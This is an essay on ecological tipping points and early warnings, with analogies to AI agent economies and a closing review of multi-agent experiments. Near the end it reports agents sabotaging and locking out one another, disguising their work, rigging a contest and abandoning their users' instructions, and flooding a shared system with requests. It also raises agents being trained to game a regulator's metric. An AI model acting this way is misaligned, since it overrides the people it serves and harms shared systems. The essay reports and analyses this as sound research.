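Officials and others released Nile perch, a predator that can weigh more than 100 kilograms, into Lake Victoria in the 1950s and early 1960s to create a more valuable fishery. The perch stayed scarce for about 20 years and then multiplied rapidly. Small native cichlids fell from about 80% of the fish by weight in surveys around 1970 to a few percent or less by the late 1980s. Perhaps 200 of the roughly 500 cichlid species disappeared.

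The perch were the trigger, but the lake was also changing slowly as nutrients from farms and towns fed algae, which made the water murkier and used up oxygen in the depths. Female cichlids recognise males of their own species partly by colour, and in murky water some species interbred until they merged.

A feedback loop may explain why the perch stayed rare for so long and then suddenly boomed. Cichlids probably ate young perch or competed with them for food. Once the cichlids declined, more young perch survived and ate the remaining cichlids. When heavy fishing reduced the number of perch in the 1990s, some cichlids increased again, mainly those that feed on plankton or debris, but the extinct species can't return.

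Meanwhile, the lake's total catch grew several-fold, and Nile perch became a major export. Factory owners and exporters gained, while many small traders who had smoked and sold native fish lost business, and people disagreed about whether the lake had "collapsed".

### Five tests for a critical transition

Ecologists reserve the term "critical transition" for the kind of collapse in the lake equation. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, list five criteria that distinguish it from other abrupt changes:

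1. The system's state changes abruptly over time.
2. Positive feedback drives the change.
3. The outside pressure increases only gradually.
4. Observations cluster around two or more separate states.
5. The system shows hysteresis, as the lake in the equation does.

Other kinds of change meet some of these criteria. If the pressure changes abruptly, the system may change abruptly too, which meets the first and fourth. A random shock can push a system into another state while the pressure stays constant, which meets all but the third and fifth. A system may also respond very steeply to gradual pressure and recover along the same path. This meets every criterion except hysteresis, and nobody can tell that hysteresis is absent until the pressure falls again.

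| Criterion | Lake Veluwe | Jamaican reefs | Newfoundland cod | Lake Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive feedback | Well supported | Plausible | Disputed | Plausible |
| Gradual pressure | Yes | Partly, but storms and disease were sudden | Partly, but cold water may have added a shock | No, a new predator arrived |
| Separate states | Yes, three | Doubtful | Unknown | Unknown |
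| Hysteresis | Probably | Not shown | Possible | Not shown |

The extinctions in Lake Victoria are permanent, but that does not establish hysteresis. Somebody would have to remove the perch and see whether the lake returned to its former state. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* that proving hysteresis means making a system collapse and then recover, which is often impossible or unethical.

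Even Lake Veluwe leaves some doubt, because a slow recovery can look like hysteresis. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, cite lakes where plants and fish took 10 to 15 years to respond to changes in nutrients. Suppose plants could grow again as soon as phosphorus fell below 0.20 milligrams per litre, but needed ten years to spread. If phosphorus fell by 0.01 a year, it would be down to 0.10 by the time the plants were back. The distinction matters for cleanup because holding phosphorus at 0.15 and waiting will work if the lake is only slow, but a lake with hysteresis may stay murky at that level forever.

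O'Brien and colleagues applied their criteria to nine lakes with long records, looking separately at the algae and the zooplankton in each. They classified 4 of the 18 records as critical transitions, and no lake had one in both groups. One part of an ecosystem can therefore tip while another shifts without tipping or stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues describe these classifications as a best guess, because conditions in some lakes may not have reversed far enough to reveal hysteresis.

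### How common are tipping points?

Four famous cases can't show what usually happens, because they became famous for being dramatic. In *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy*, Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues (2022) distinguish between demonstrating a theory, which means collecting cases that fit, and investigating it, which means finding out what proportion of all relevant cases fit. They think ecology has done too much demonstrating, partly because journals prefer a clear example to a messy negative result. The Regime Shifts Database, described by Rocha and colleagues, holds more than 3,500 case studies. It includes only cases where someone has proposed a clear feedback, so it shows that many candidates exist but not how common they are.

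Norberg and colleagues also discuss the largest attempt to measure how common thresholds are, led by the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand in 2020. Hillebrand's team combined 36 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of earlier studies), covering about 4,600 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 of the 36, the response of ecosystems changed as the pressure increased. If thresholds were common, the responses should also have become much more varied above a certain pressure, because some ecosystems would have tipped and others would not. Only three meta-analyses showed a pattern consistent with this, and none showed two separate clusters of responses.

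Other ecologists replied that combining many cases can hide thresholds that exist in each one. If ten lakes each lost all their plants suddenly, the first at a pressure of 10, the next at 20 and so on up to 100, their average plant cover would fall by a tenth at each step, which looks gradual. The lakes would still form two clusters, one with plants and one without, but noisy measurements can blur those as well. Hillebrand's team had found that a moderate amount of noise was enough to hide thresholds they had built into simulated data. The result therefore shows that people can seldom locate a tipping point from field data, not that tipping points are rare. This makes it hard to set a limit just below one.

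The two sides also disagree about what to tell governments. In *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), a report by the German science news service idw, Hillebrand warns that people who wait for clear tipping points may overlook small changes that add up, and may gradually come to see a damaged ecosystem as normal. Hillebrand's critics answer that a suspected threshold can make people more careful even if nobody knows where it is, as it has in experiments where groups shared a resource.

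Davidson and colleagues found no sign of alternative stable states in shallow lakes, which should be the strongest case for the theory because its supporters cite them most often. The study covered 902 lakes in Denmark and the United States, with 2,986 summer averages of nutrients and of chlorophyll, a measure of algae. If lakes had two stable states, averaging over several years would separate the two groups more clearly, and nutrients alone would not predict chlorophyll any better. But in the 99 lakes with enough data, nutrients explained 71% of the variation in chlorophyll in single years and 84% in five-year averages. The lakes formed one continuous group, and simulated lakes without alternative states produced the same pattern.

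This is strong evidence against a general rule, but it doesn't rule out individual exceptions. In another of the team's simulations, lakes that switched only occasionally and didn't stay in the other state looked much like lakes with no second state. Rocha and colleagues add that such studies test the theory only in part, because it concerns how fast nutrients flow into a lake, while the available data often record only how much is in the water. Measuring the wrong variable can also hide a threshold. *Integrating water depth to predict the threshold of collapse and recovery* reports no sign of two states when researchers compared plants with turbidity (how cloudy the water is), but two states appeared when they multiplied turbidity by depth. Plants collapsed at about 82 on this combined scale and recovered at about 10, although these figures come from comparing sites, not from watching one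 lake collapse and recover.

Longer records may reveal changes that a few decades of monitoring miss. *Special feature*, an overview of studies that use sediments and other long-term archives, describes many cases in which ecosystems reorganised in response to outside pressure. An ecosystem can reorganise without going through a critical transition, so these findings are compatible with Hillebrand's.

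On this evidence, some ecosystems do change abruptly and stay changed, and positive feedback is often involved. Rising pressure can cause a sudden, irreversible collapse, but that is probably not the usual response.

### Large systems fall faster for their size

In *Regime shifts occur disproportionately faster in larger ecosystems*, Cooper, Willcock and Dearing (2020) studied how long a shift takes once it has begun. They collected 42 cases, of which 25 were in the sea, 13 in fresh water and 4 on land. Each shift had to have been observed, not just modelled, with clearly different states before and after and a cause beyond normal seasonal variation. It also had to last for the whole period of the original study, unless people had deliberately reversed it.

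Larger ecosystems took longer to change, but the time rose more slowly than area, roughly as area to the power 0.22. An ecosystem a thousand times as large took about 4.6 times as long. By this rule, the coral reefs of the Caribbean would collapse in about 15 years and the Amazon rainforest in about 49. The range for the Amazon is wide, from 10 to 260 years, because area explains only about half of the variation in time.

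The pattern held when Cooper and colleagues removed any single case or randomly changed the durations by up to 50%. The choice of cases is harder to correct for. The study includes only shifts that happened, so it can't show how likely large ecosystems are to shift. Few records cover centuries, so very slow changes in large ecosystems may be missing, which would make these ecosystems seem to shift faster than they do.

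Cooper and colleagues then used computer models to study the effect of structure. In a model of wolves, sheep and grass, dividing the landscape into isolated compartments slowed the overall shift, because each compartment had to collapse separately. A simpler model of cells that live or die according to their neighbours gave the same result. In a model of a language spreading through a social network, the change went faster when a few people had far more connections than the rest. The total number of connections did not affect the speed, and neither did the distance wolves and sheep could travel.

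Compartments, which ecologists call modules, may also help an ecosystem resist a shift, but Cooper and colleagues doubt that they can slow a shift much once it has begun. Stress can weaken every module at once, and the failure of one can then make neighbouring modules fail. How long a large, undisturbed ecosystem has been stable is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it could collapse.

Cooper and colleagues expect social and economic systems, such as lending between banks, to behave differently from ecosystems, with collapse time rising faster than size. When they added social collapses to their data, the results moved in that direction, but they had too few cases to be sure. The figure of 0.22 therefore shouldn't be applied to a population of AI agents, which also has no obvious area.

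### When conditions change too fast

Limiting the amount of pressure on an ecosystem may not prevent an abrupt change if the pressure rises too quickly. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* (Chaparro-Pedraza, 2021) models a single population, a predator with its prey, and a shallow lake. In each model, a species can evolve as conditions worsen.

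In the population model, stress is the gap between current conditions and those the population was originally suited to. A population that can't evolve collapses when stress exceeds 1.95, but evolution can raise this tipping point to 2.2. If stress rises to 2.0 over 100 days and stays there, a population that can evolve survives. If the same rise takes 50 days, the population collapses because it doesn't have time to evolve enough, even though stress never reaches 2.2.

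Populations with more genetic variation evolve faster, so they can survive a quicker rise in stress. In some versions of the model, a collapsed population recovers by itself while stress remains high, because the few survivors keep adapting. A real population might die out first, and would then come back only if better-adapted individuals arrived from elsewhere.

Evolution doesn't necessarily protect an ecosystem from collapse. Chaparro-Pedraza suggests that if a competitor or the prey evolved instead, the tipping point might move to a lower level of stress. In the cod fishery, fish began to mature younger and smaller before the collapse, probably because fish that matured later were more likely to be caught before they could breed. Smaller fish lay fewer eggs, which may have slowed the stock's recovery.

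These results come from models. As of 2021, nobody had documented a natural ecosystem shifting because of the speed of change alone, and past records rarely include the data on evolving traits needed to detect such a shift.

### What carries over to AI systems

AI agents, like fishing fleets, depend on shared resources. The agents share computing power, electricity and the time of the people who check their work. If thousands of agents send their work to the same small group of reviewers, approvals might keep arriving on time because the reviewers check less and less carefully. Counting approvals would then be as misleading as counting the trawlers' catches.

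Jamaica's reefs suggest how a loss of diversity could go unnoticed. Seaweed did not spread when most of the grazing fish disappeared, because one species of urchin was still eating it. Companies could likewise stop using independent AI models, or stop training people to do the work, without noticing any harm until the one remaining system failed.

The speed of change may matter as much as the total amount. AI developers release new models every few months, while courts, schools and regulators take years to adapt. If Chaparro-Pedraza's result applies to an AI economy, a level of automation that would be safe if reached gradually over 20 years could be disastrous if reached in two. Nobody has tested whether it does, and the structural similarity between ecosystems and an AI economy is only a reason to investigate.

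One important difference between ecosystems and AI systems may be agency, the capacity to act on one's own choices. Rocha and colleagues observe that research on regime shifts has paid little attention to it. Unlike algae, AI agents might foresee a collapse and agree to grow more slowly. These abilities don't guarantee stability. The people who fished for cod could also plan and negotiate, and they had a government to enforce limits, but they lacked an accurate count of the fish. Foresight can even cause a collapse, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money.

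AI agents can also copy themselves. Cod take years to mature, but an owner could restore a deleted agent from a stored copy in minutes, so recovery might be much faster. Copying would also let a harmful agent spread in far less time than the roughly 20 years the Nile perch needed. Whatever depends on the agents may not recover as easily as they do. Rocha and colleagues similarly point out that Arctic sea ice might return if the climate cooled, but extinct species and lost ways of life would not.

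Owners can also redesign their agents, which changes the stable states the system can settle into. They could remove a dangerous feedback loop as soon as they recognised it, or create one by accident with a routine update. Either change might make an estimate of the tipping point out of date within months.

A degraded state can be very stable. A murky lake may recover from a storm as reliably as a clear one, and the Nile perch fishery has lasted for decades. An AI economy in which people had lost their influence might be just as stable, and harder to reverse. Algae keep a lake murky only by physical means, such as blocking light, but companies that profited from such an economy could lobby against reform, buy up rivals and direct their agents to defend the arrangement.

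## What happened when people tried to steer ecosystems

The managers of Newfoundland's cod could limit the catch, but they overestimated the number of fish and didn't see the need for limits until it was too late. Ecologists have since deliberately disturbed whole lakes to test whether people can detect an approaching change in time to stop it.

### Stopping an algal bloom

The most direct test is *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017), by Michael Pace and colleagues. They fertilised Peter Lake, a small lake in Michigan, to provoke a bloom of cyanobacteria, the organisms that turned Lake Veluwe murky. Before they began, they set the warning levels at which they would stop. For comparison, they left a second lake alone and kept fertilising a third.

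In June 2015, researchers added 3.0 milligrams of phosphorus and 20.3 milligrams of nitrogen per square metre to Peter Lake each day (Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson, 2019, *Long-term studies and reproducibility*). The phosphorus dose was ten times the natural supply, but only about 80 grams a day for the whole 2.7-hectare lake. The team monitored algal pigments, dissolved oxygen and pH, tracking how widely the readings varied and how closely each one resembled the one before (autocorrelation). After 28 days, these indicators had crossed levels set in advance, and the team stopped adding nutrients on 30 June.

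Pigments, oxygen and pH quickly fell to levels similar to those in the unfertilised lake, while the lake that still received nutrients had a large bloom. Chlorophyll in Peter Lake had averaged 15.6 milligrams per cubic metre when nutrients were being added, compared with between 1.7 and 9.7 in most summers without them.

We can't be certain how large the 2015 bloom would have become if the team had kept adding nutrients. Researchers fertilised Peter Lake in nine summers between 1993 and 2015, and in seven of them chlorophyll rose roughly in proportion to the dose. In 2013 and 2014 it rose much less than expected, even though the daily dose in 2014 was the same as in 2015 and continued for 87 days. The water was unusually brown in those two years, which may have left the algae short of light. The 2015 bloom might therefore have stayed small even if the team had continued, but it declined rapidly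 as soon as the nutrients stopped, which suggests that stopping them caused the decline.

Peter Lake was also easy to rescue because the effects of earlier fertilising faded quickly. Its spring phosphorus averaged 13.7 milligrams per cubic metre after fertilised summers and 13.3 after unfertilised ones, so almost nothing carried over. In the lake equation, by contrast, nutrients from the lake bed keep the water murky long after the inflow has fallen. The experiment shows that people can stop a bloom in a lake that recovers readily, but it did not test a lake with strong hysteresis.

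The team could also cut off the nutrients at once, but when nutrients come from farms, fertiliser already in the soil may keep washing into a lake for decades. Pace said in *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016) that it would be "better to reduce nutrient inputs from the start" than to rely on warnings.

Managers who can't quickly cut the nutrients in a lake sometimes remove fish instead. *What is the influence of a reduction of planktivorous and benthivorous fish*, a systematic review, examines the removal of fish that eat zooplankton or stir up the mud. One to three years after removal, people could see between 0.23 and 0.70 metres deeper into the water than in the same lakes before treatment, and chlorophyll was 14 to 52 micrograms per litre lower. Since managers tend to treat a lake after a bad spell, some of the improvement might have happened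 anyway.

Other managers add fish. According to *Eco-Environmental, Health and Socio-Economic Perspectives on Cyanobacteria and Cyanotoxins*, silver and bighead carp, which filter algae from the water, substantially reduced cyanobacteria in 37 of 42 experiments. In China's Lake Donghu, blooms covered 87% of the water in 2021 and none in 2022, after managers increased the stock of carp. But the carp eat large colonies more effectively than small algae, so the small algae increased. Either removing or adding fish can clear a lake, depending on what the fish eat, so managers have to know the food web before choosing.

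### Why a weakening system fluctuates more

The warning levels in Peter Lake rely on the slower recovery that appeared in the lake equation near its tipping point. Ecologists call this critical slowing down.

Wind and rain disturb the lake all the time, so its slower recovery can be detected without deliberately pushing it. Suppose someone takes a reading once per unit of time. At the initial return rate of 0.93 in the equation, about 39% of a disturbance remains at the next reading. Near the tipping point, where the rate is 0.35, about 70% remains, so successive readings are more alike and their autocorrelation rises from 0.39 to 0.70. The readings also vary more, because new disturbances add to old ones that haven't faded. Their variance is inversely proportional to the return rate, so it becomes about 2.7 times as large.

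These signals are attractive because a manager can calculate them without knowing the lake's equation or where its tipping point is. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) had already looked for them in a food web. Over three years they gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, to a lake where small fish dominated. The small fish became scarce, larger zooplankton took over, and the numbers of algae and zooplankton swung strongly during the change. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the new food web had settled, while a neighbouring lake showed no such change. Carpenter and colleagues did not try to stop the shift, but the later experiment in Peter Lake tested whether a warning could help to prevent a bloom.

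Some collapses give no such warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, explain that slowing down occurs when conditions gradually weaken the pull back towards the resting state. A sudden shock can make a healthy system collapse before any slowing occurs. Conditions may also change faster than the system can follow. The disease that killed Jamaica's urchins was a sudden shock, and slowing down would not have predicted it.

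Fluctuations can even shrink as the danger grows. In the landscape of valleys, the ball returns more slowly when the valley floor flattens. If the valley narrows instead, the ball returns faster and moves less. A manager waiting for larger fluctuations would see a system that seemed to be getting calmer. Rising variance can also come before a smooth, reversible change, so it doesn't show that a collapse is coming.

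### How often the warnings are right

Early warnings have a fairly good record in experiments. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, report on six whole-lake fertilisations, five of which produced blooms. At least one indicator gave warning in all but one instance, between 1 and 61 days ahead. A manager with one day's notice could do little more than tell people not to swim, while 61 days would leave time to change a great deal.

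Some indicators are more reliable than others. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* compares alarms from fertilised lakes with false alarms from periods when nobody was pushing a lake towards a bloom. Alarms based on the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent in the fertilised lakes. Alarms based on autocorrelation were no more frequent there than the false alarms. Differences between places within the lake also gave little or no warning, although *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) had found that such differences changed before a bloom.

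Even the best of these indicators would produce many false alarms if blooms were rare. Suppose a bloom follows 5% of two-week periods, and an alarm is five times as likely in those periods as in the rest. Then a bloom would follow only about 21% of alarms. That may be good enough to justify turning off a pump, but it is a weak basis for telling every farm in a region to stop using fertiliser.

Warning signals are less reliable in lakes outside experiments. Gsell and colleagues (2016) tested four common indicators on five freshwater ecosystems that had changed suddenly. Most cases showed some warning, but the indicators often gave conflicting results. O'Brien and colleagues studied nine lakes and processed the data in the way that most favoured each method, yet most indicators still did no better than chance. Methods that combined data on several kinds of plankton did slightly better, while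 a machine-learning model trained to recognise tipping points did poorly.

One reason is that most of the changes in those lakes were not critical transitions, so there may have been no slowing down to detect. The data were also much more limited than in the experiments. The records before a transition covered 9 to 30 years, or at most 30 data points if the readings are yearly averages, and there was no untouched lake nearby to show the effects of the weather.

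Simpler measurements may be more useful for predicting blooms. *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms* (Tassone, Foster and colleagues, 2026) examines eight American lakes. Signals based on how much oxygen each lake's organisms produced and consumed detected 86% of blooms, but water temperature and chlorophyll were stronger indicators. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes advise managers to use warning signals alongside other monitoring and to treat them as evidence that the risk has changed, because the signals can't show when a collapse will come or what will follow it.

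### How control can make a system fragile

In Peter Lake, people removed a pressure they had added themselves. Much environmental management instead suppresses natural ups and downs such as floods, fires and insect outbreaks. Holling and Meffe (1996) argue in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* that this usually works at first and then makes the system less able to withstand a disturbance. The early success also leads agencies to cut research and monitoring and concentrate on efficient control, while industries that depend on continued control grow.

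Fire suppression in the western United States is the best-known case. Dry ponderosa pine forests used to burn every few years to every few decades. The fires stayed near the ground, killing seedlings and clearing dead wood but doing little harm to old trees with thick bark. After enormous fires in 1910, the US Forest Service set out to suppress fire, and in 1935 it told crews to control every new fire by 10 a.m. the next day. The burned area fell and stayed low for decades.

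Meanwhile, seedlings that fire would have killed grew up between the old trees. Many stands went from dozens of trees per hectare to many hundreds, and the young trees let flames climb into the treetops. People built houses nearby. Crews also put out the fires that started in mild weather, which were the easiest to stop and would have done the most good. The fires that escaped them burned in hot, dry and windy conditions, often so fiercely that they killed the old trees too. The Forest Service dropped the 10 a.m. rule in 1978, but by 2015 it was spending more than half its budget on fire, up from 16% in 1995.

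Suppression is only part of the explanation. A warmer, drier climate has also made fires larger, and some high-elevation lodgepole pine forests have always burned in rare, severe fires, so suppression changed them less. The evidence for suppression's effect is stronger in dry pine forests, partly because similar forests in Mexico's Sierra San Pedro Mártir mountains, where systematic suppression began only around 1970, remained much more open.

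In 1952 the Canadian province of New Brunswick began spraying its forests with DDT from aircraft to control the spruce budworm, an insect whose natural outbreaks Holling had studied. The province wanted to save fir trees that its paper mills needed. The spray killed enough caterpillars for the trees to keep most of their needles and survive. But Holling argued that this also preserved the insects' food and so prolonged the outbreak. The budworm stayed fairly common over a wide area and could multiply if the spraying stopped. The mills came to depend on the wood, and the province kept spraying for about four decades, eventually replacing DDT with other insecticides.

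Nova Scotia decided in the 1970s not to spray Cape Breton Island. The budworm killed most of the mature fir there, the outbreak collapsed within a few years, and young fir grew back. Spraying therefore gave New Brunswick decades of timber, but the province found it hard to stop. The ecologist T. Royama disputed Holling's explanation in 1984, arguing that budworm numbers rise and fall mainly because of natural enemies such as parasites and disease. If Royama is right, the spraying prolonged the outbreak less than Holling thought.

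*The Pathology of Command and Control* (Cox, 2016) combines Holling and Meffe's argument with two similar ones into a causal chain. A central authority much more powerful than the people it governs manages a system it understands poorly. Its experts reduce the problem to one or a few measurable outputs, such as timber. The authority then imposes a technical fix that raises these outputs and suppresses whatever the simplified picture leaves out, such as small fires. The system loses variety and becomes more vulnerable. When it starts to deteriorate, the authority applies more of the same fix, because its staff, equipment and the industries around it all favour that response.

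Cox adds that control can also fail when one rule covers many different places and fits some of them badly. The 10 a.m. rule, for example, applied equally to dry pine forests and high lodgepole forests. Cox also notes that the authority need not be a government. A company that ran most of the world's AI agents and tuned them all to reduce one measured kind of error could fail in the same way.

Like the best-known ecosystem collapses, these cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often control fails. Central campaigns also eradicated smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest without making people or cattle more fragile. Suppression causes trouble when the thing suppressed was useful, as small fires were. Holling and Meffe therefore propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation, which requires first finding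 out which variation is critical.

### Learning while managing

Adaptive management, Holling's method of treating policies as experiments, is supposed to help managers learn how an ecosystem works. They keep control of the ecosystem but don't claim to understand it in advance.

Duck hunting in the United States shows how an agency can act without first resolving a scientific dispute. Biologists disagreed about whether hunting reduced the number of mallards or mostly killed ducks that would have died anyway, and about how strongly crowding limited breeding. In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service turned these disagreements into four models and gave them equal weight. Each year the agency forecasts the mallard population with each model, counts the ducks, and gives the most accurate models more weight in setting the next season's hunting limits. The counts have increasingly supported weak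 effects of crowding, but they have provided less evidence about the effect of hunting.

Few projects have gone so well. Carl Walters, who helped develop adaptive management, reported in 1997 that only seven of the 25 river and coastal planning exercises he had joined led to large experiments, and that only two of those experiments were well designed. *Appraising adaptive management* (Lee, 1999) similarly concluded that the approach had been more influential as an idea than as a practical way to learn about ecosystems.

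Lee, a social scientist who had tried to use the method as an official, gives several reasons. Experiments are slow and expensive. Organisations reward managers for pursuing a goal steadily, but a good experimenter has to welcome surprises. The results can also embarrass the manager by showing that a policy doesn't work or showing whose interests it serves. People whose livelihoods are at stake may resist or sabotage an experiment, and even a weak group can delay one long enough to ruin it. Lee therefore recommends starting an experiment only after the opposing sides have agreed which questions it should answer.

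Without a proper experiment, managers can easily credit an intervention for an improvement it didn't cause. They usually act in unusually bad years, which tend to be followed by better ones. If a regulator of AI agents introduced a new limit after the worst month of failures on record, failures would probably fall the next month even if the limit did nothing.

### Where steering worked

The people managing Peter Lake and the mallards had four advantages. They knew what they could change, the system responded soon, they could measure the response, and they had something to compare it with.

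| Case | What people could change | When the important effects appeared | What they measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Lake | Nutrient supply | Within weeks | Pigments, oxygen and pH | Two other lakes |
| Mallard hunting | Length of season and number of ducks per hunter | Within a year | Yearly duck counts | Forecasts from rival models |
| Fire suppression | Number of fires put out early | After decades | Area burned | Little until researchers studied unsuppressed forests |
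| Budworm spraying | Number of caterpillars | Within weeks for needles, decades for the forest | Condition of the trees | Cape Breton, much later |

Fire crews and budworm sprayers also saw quick results, but on the wrong measure. Firefighting reduced the burned area at once, while young trees and dead wood built up for decades. Quick feedback is useful only if it includes the slow-changing variable. Similarly, a fall in reported errors by AI agents could be misleading if fewer people each year were able to notice errors.

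Some of these conditions are easier to meet with AI agents than with lakes. A company that hosts thousands of agents can record every transaction, slow the agents down within seconds, and apply a new limit to a random half of them. It can't run the same test on a whole economy, because there is no untouched copy to compare it with. Frequent updates are also a problem, because a warning based on weeks of readings means little if the agents were replaced yesterday.

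Monitoring algae also doesn't change how they behave. If a regulator restricted AI agents whenever their trading became more volatile, though, owners would have a reason to train the agents to keep that one measure low, and the market might look calm to the regulator just when it was close to failing.

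## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Researchers can restart a population of AI agents as often as they like and change one thing each time, which they can't do with a lake or an economy. Since 2024, several teams have put agents in situations where they could share, fight, agree or collude without anyone directing them. Most of these populations had a single owner and ran for a few hours or a few hundred rounds, and the agents had little at stake beyond points.

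### Sharing a scarce resource

Suppose seven electric cars share two charging points and can't communicate. Each car's software decides for itself whether to try to charge, and the system overloads if more than two try at once. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied this kind of problem with seven language models small enough to run inside a device. In each of 500 rounds:

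1. Each model received a list of how many agents had recently tried to use the resource, and predicted the next number.
2. A separate program, which knew the capacity, turned this into a probability that there would be enough room.
3. "Followers" usually tried when their model predicted enough room. "Anti-followers" usually did the opposite.
4. If there was enough room, agents that had tried gained a point and agents that had held back lost one. If the system overloaded, those that had held back gained the point.

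The results depended on the ratio of capacity C to the number of agents N. When this ratio was below about 0.5, populations of different models that learned from their scores overloaded the system more often than the simplest population did. Above about 0.5, they overloaded it less often, and when capacity was plentiful they hardly ever did.

Johnson calculated the simplest population's results from a formula in which every agent tries with probability C/N. Somebody who knew the capacity (C) and the number of agents (N) would have to set that rate, so the population's success under scarcity is a case of good design rather than of simple agents balancing themselves.

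With two charging points, each car would try with probability 2/7. There is a 9.5% chance that no car tries, a 26.6% chance that one does, and a 31.9% chance that two do. These add up to 68%, so the system overloads in the other 32% of rounds. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Charging points for seven cars | C/N | Preset chance that each car tries | Rounds with an overload |
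|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 1/7 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 2/7 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 5/7 | 36% |

Johnson advises a city with seven cars to install cheap, identical software if it has two charging points, and to pay for diverse models that learn if it has five. The cheap software needs the right rate built in, and somebody has to change that rate when an eighth car arrives or a charger breaks. With five points, the learning populations cut overloads from 36% to almost none. But in the most sophisticated population, only three or four cars tried to charge at a time, so one or two points were usually idle.

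That population also had a program that let agents with similar habits form groups. The agents typically split into three followers, three anti-followers and one loner. A group of three acting together overloads two charging points but not five. Identical models that learned did worst under scarcity, because all seven could move together. So diversity increased overloads only compared with the preset rate, and among the populations that learned, the diverse ones did better.

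With a capacity of one, the group-forming population overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, while its followers won 84.2% of the time. Only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so in at least 75.7% of all rounds the followers "won" by holding back while the others overloaded the system. A car that won this way would have avoided a jam without charging its battery, so the high win rate does not mean that a few agents profited from everyone else's failure.

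The seven models were tiny and only predicted numbers, while other programs did the learning and grouping. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave much larger models a similar game and told them the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and a capacity of two, agents that flipped coins would overload the system 31% of the time (5 of 16 equally likely cases). Groups of smaller commercial models overloaded it 54% of the time, and groups of larger ones 72.5%.

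This is weak evidence that capability makes sharing harder. The runs also differed in the personalities that the instructions gave the agents and in how much randomness the agents used. Mori and Johnson also classify 19 of 20 agents in large-model groups of four as a type that took part in overloads in only 21% of rounds on average. An overload needs at least three of the four agents, so in groups that overload 72.5% of the time, the average agent must take part in overloads in at least 54% of rounds. The 21% and 72.5% figures can't both be right if they describe the same runs.

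The instructions had a clearer effect. When three agents shared one place, a group told to be optimistic overloaded it in 89% of rounds, while a group told to be cautious did so in 25%. Caution also had a drawback, because across all the runs the agents that asked least often averaged 73.5 rounds in a row without getting the resource.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, describes a more realistic case of overuse. In one experiment, agents managed jobs for a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. This acceptance rate shows how much effort the agents wasted, but not how many more jobs the system would have accepted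 if they had taken turns. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but warns that its success would depend on their instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

The same study tested what happens when agents can't all succeed. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

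All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the shared machine and disguised their own work to protect it. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- **Force:** one agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to stop.
- **No settlement:** the fight was still going on when time ran out.

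With Mythos 5, the most capable model in the test, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or without a settlement. This is some of the best experimental evidence for self-balancing, since no referee told the agents to stop. In many of the successful runs, the agents explained their instructions to one another, apologised, removed the harmful programs and asked a person to decide.

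But the newer models, Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, often locked the other agents out first and made peace later. Anthropic concludes that its most capable models aren't strictly better at settling conflicts, because they can also take forceful action faster. The researchers can count such a run as a truce in a four-hour experiment, but if the shared machine had been managing a hospital's records, a lockout of even ten minutes might have done serious harm.

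Some truces also set aside what the users had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. At most one of the three users could have got what they wanted, and the agents decided which one through the contest. People still make that decision when agents stop and ask. The 98% includes runs that ended in either way.

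All three agents in each run were copies of one model, so an agent that offered a truce was offering it to others with the same tendencies. The experiment can't show what happens when Mythos 5 meets a rival company's model that keeps fighting. An agent that readily makes peace might get such a rival to stop fighting, or the rival might learn to take advantage of it.

### How groups come to agree

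Agents can settle into a pattern without a conflict. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five turns, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

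With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also agreed. Pairs were rewarded for matching, but the group was not rewarded for agreeing as a whole, so the shared convention emerged without anyone planning it.

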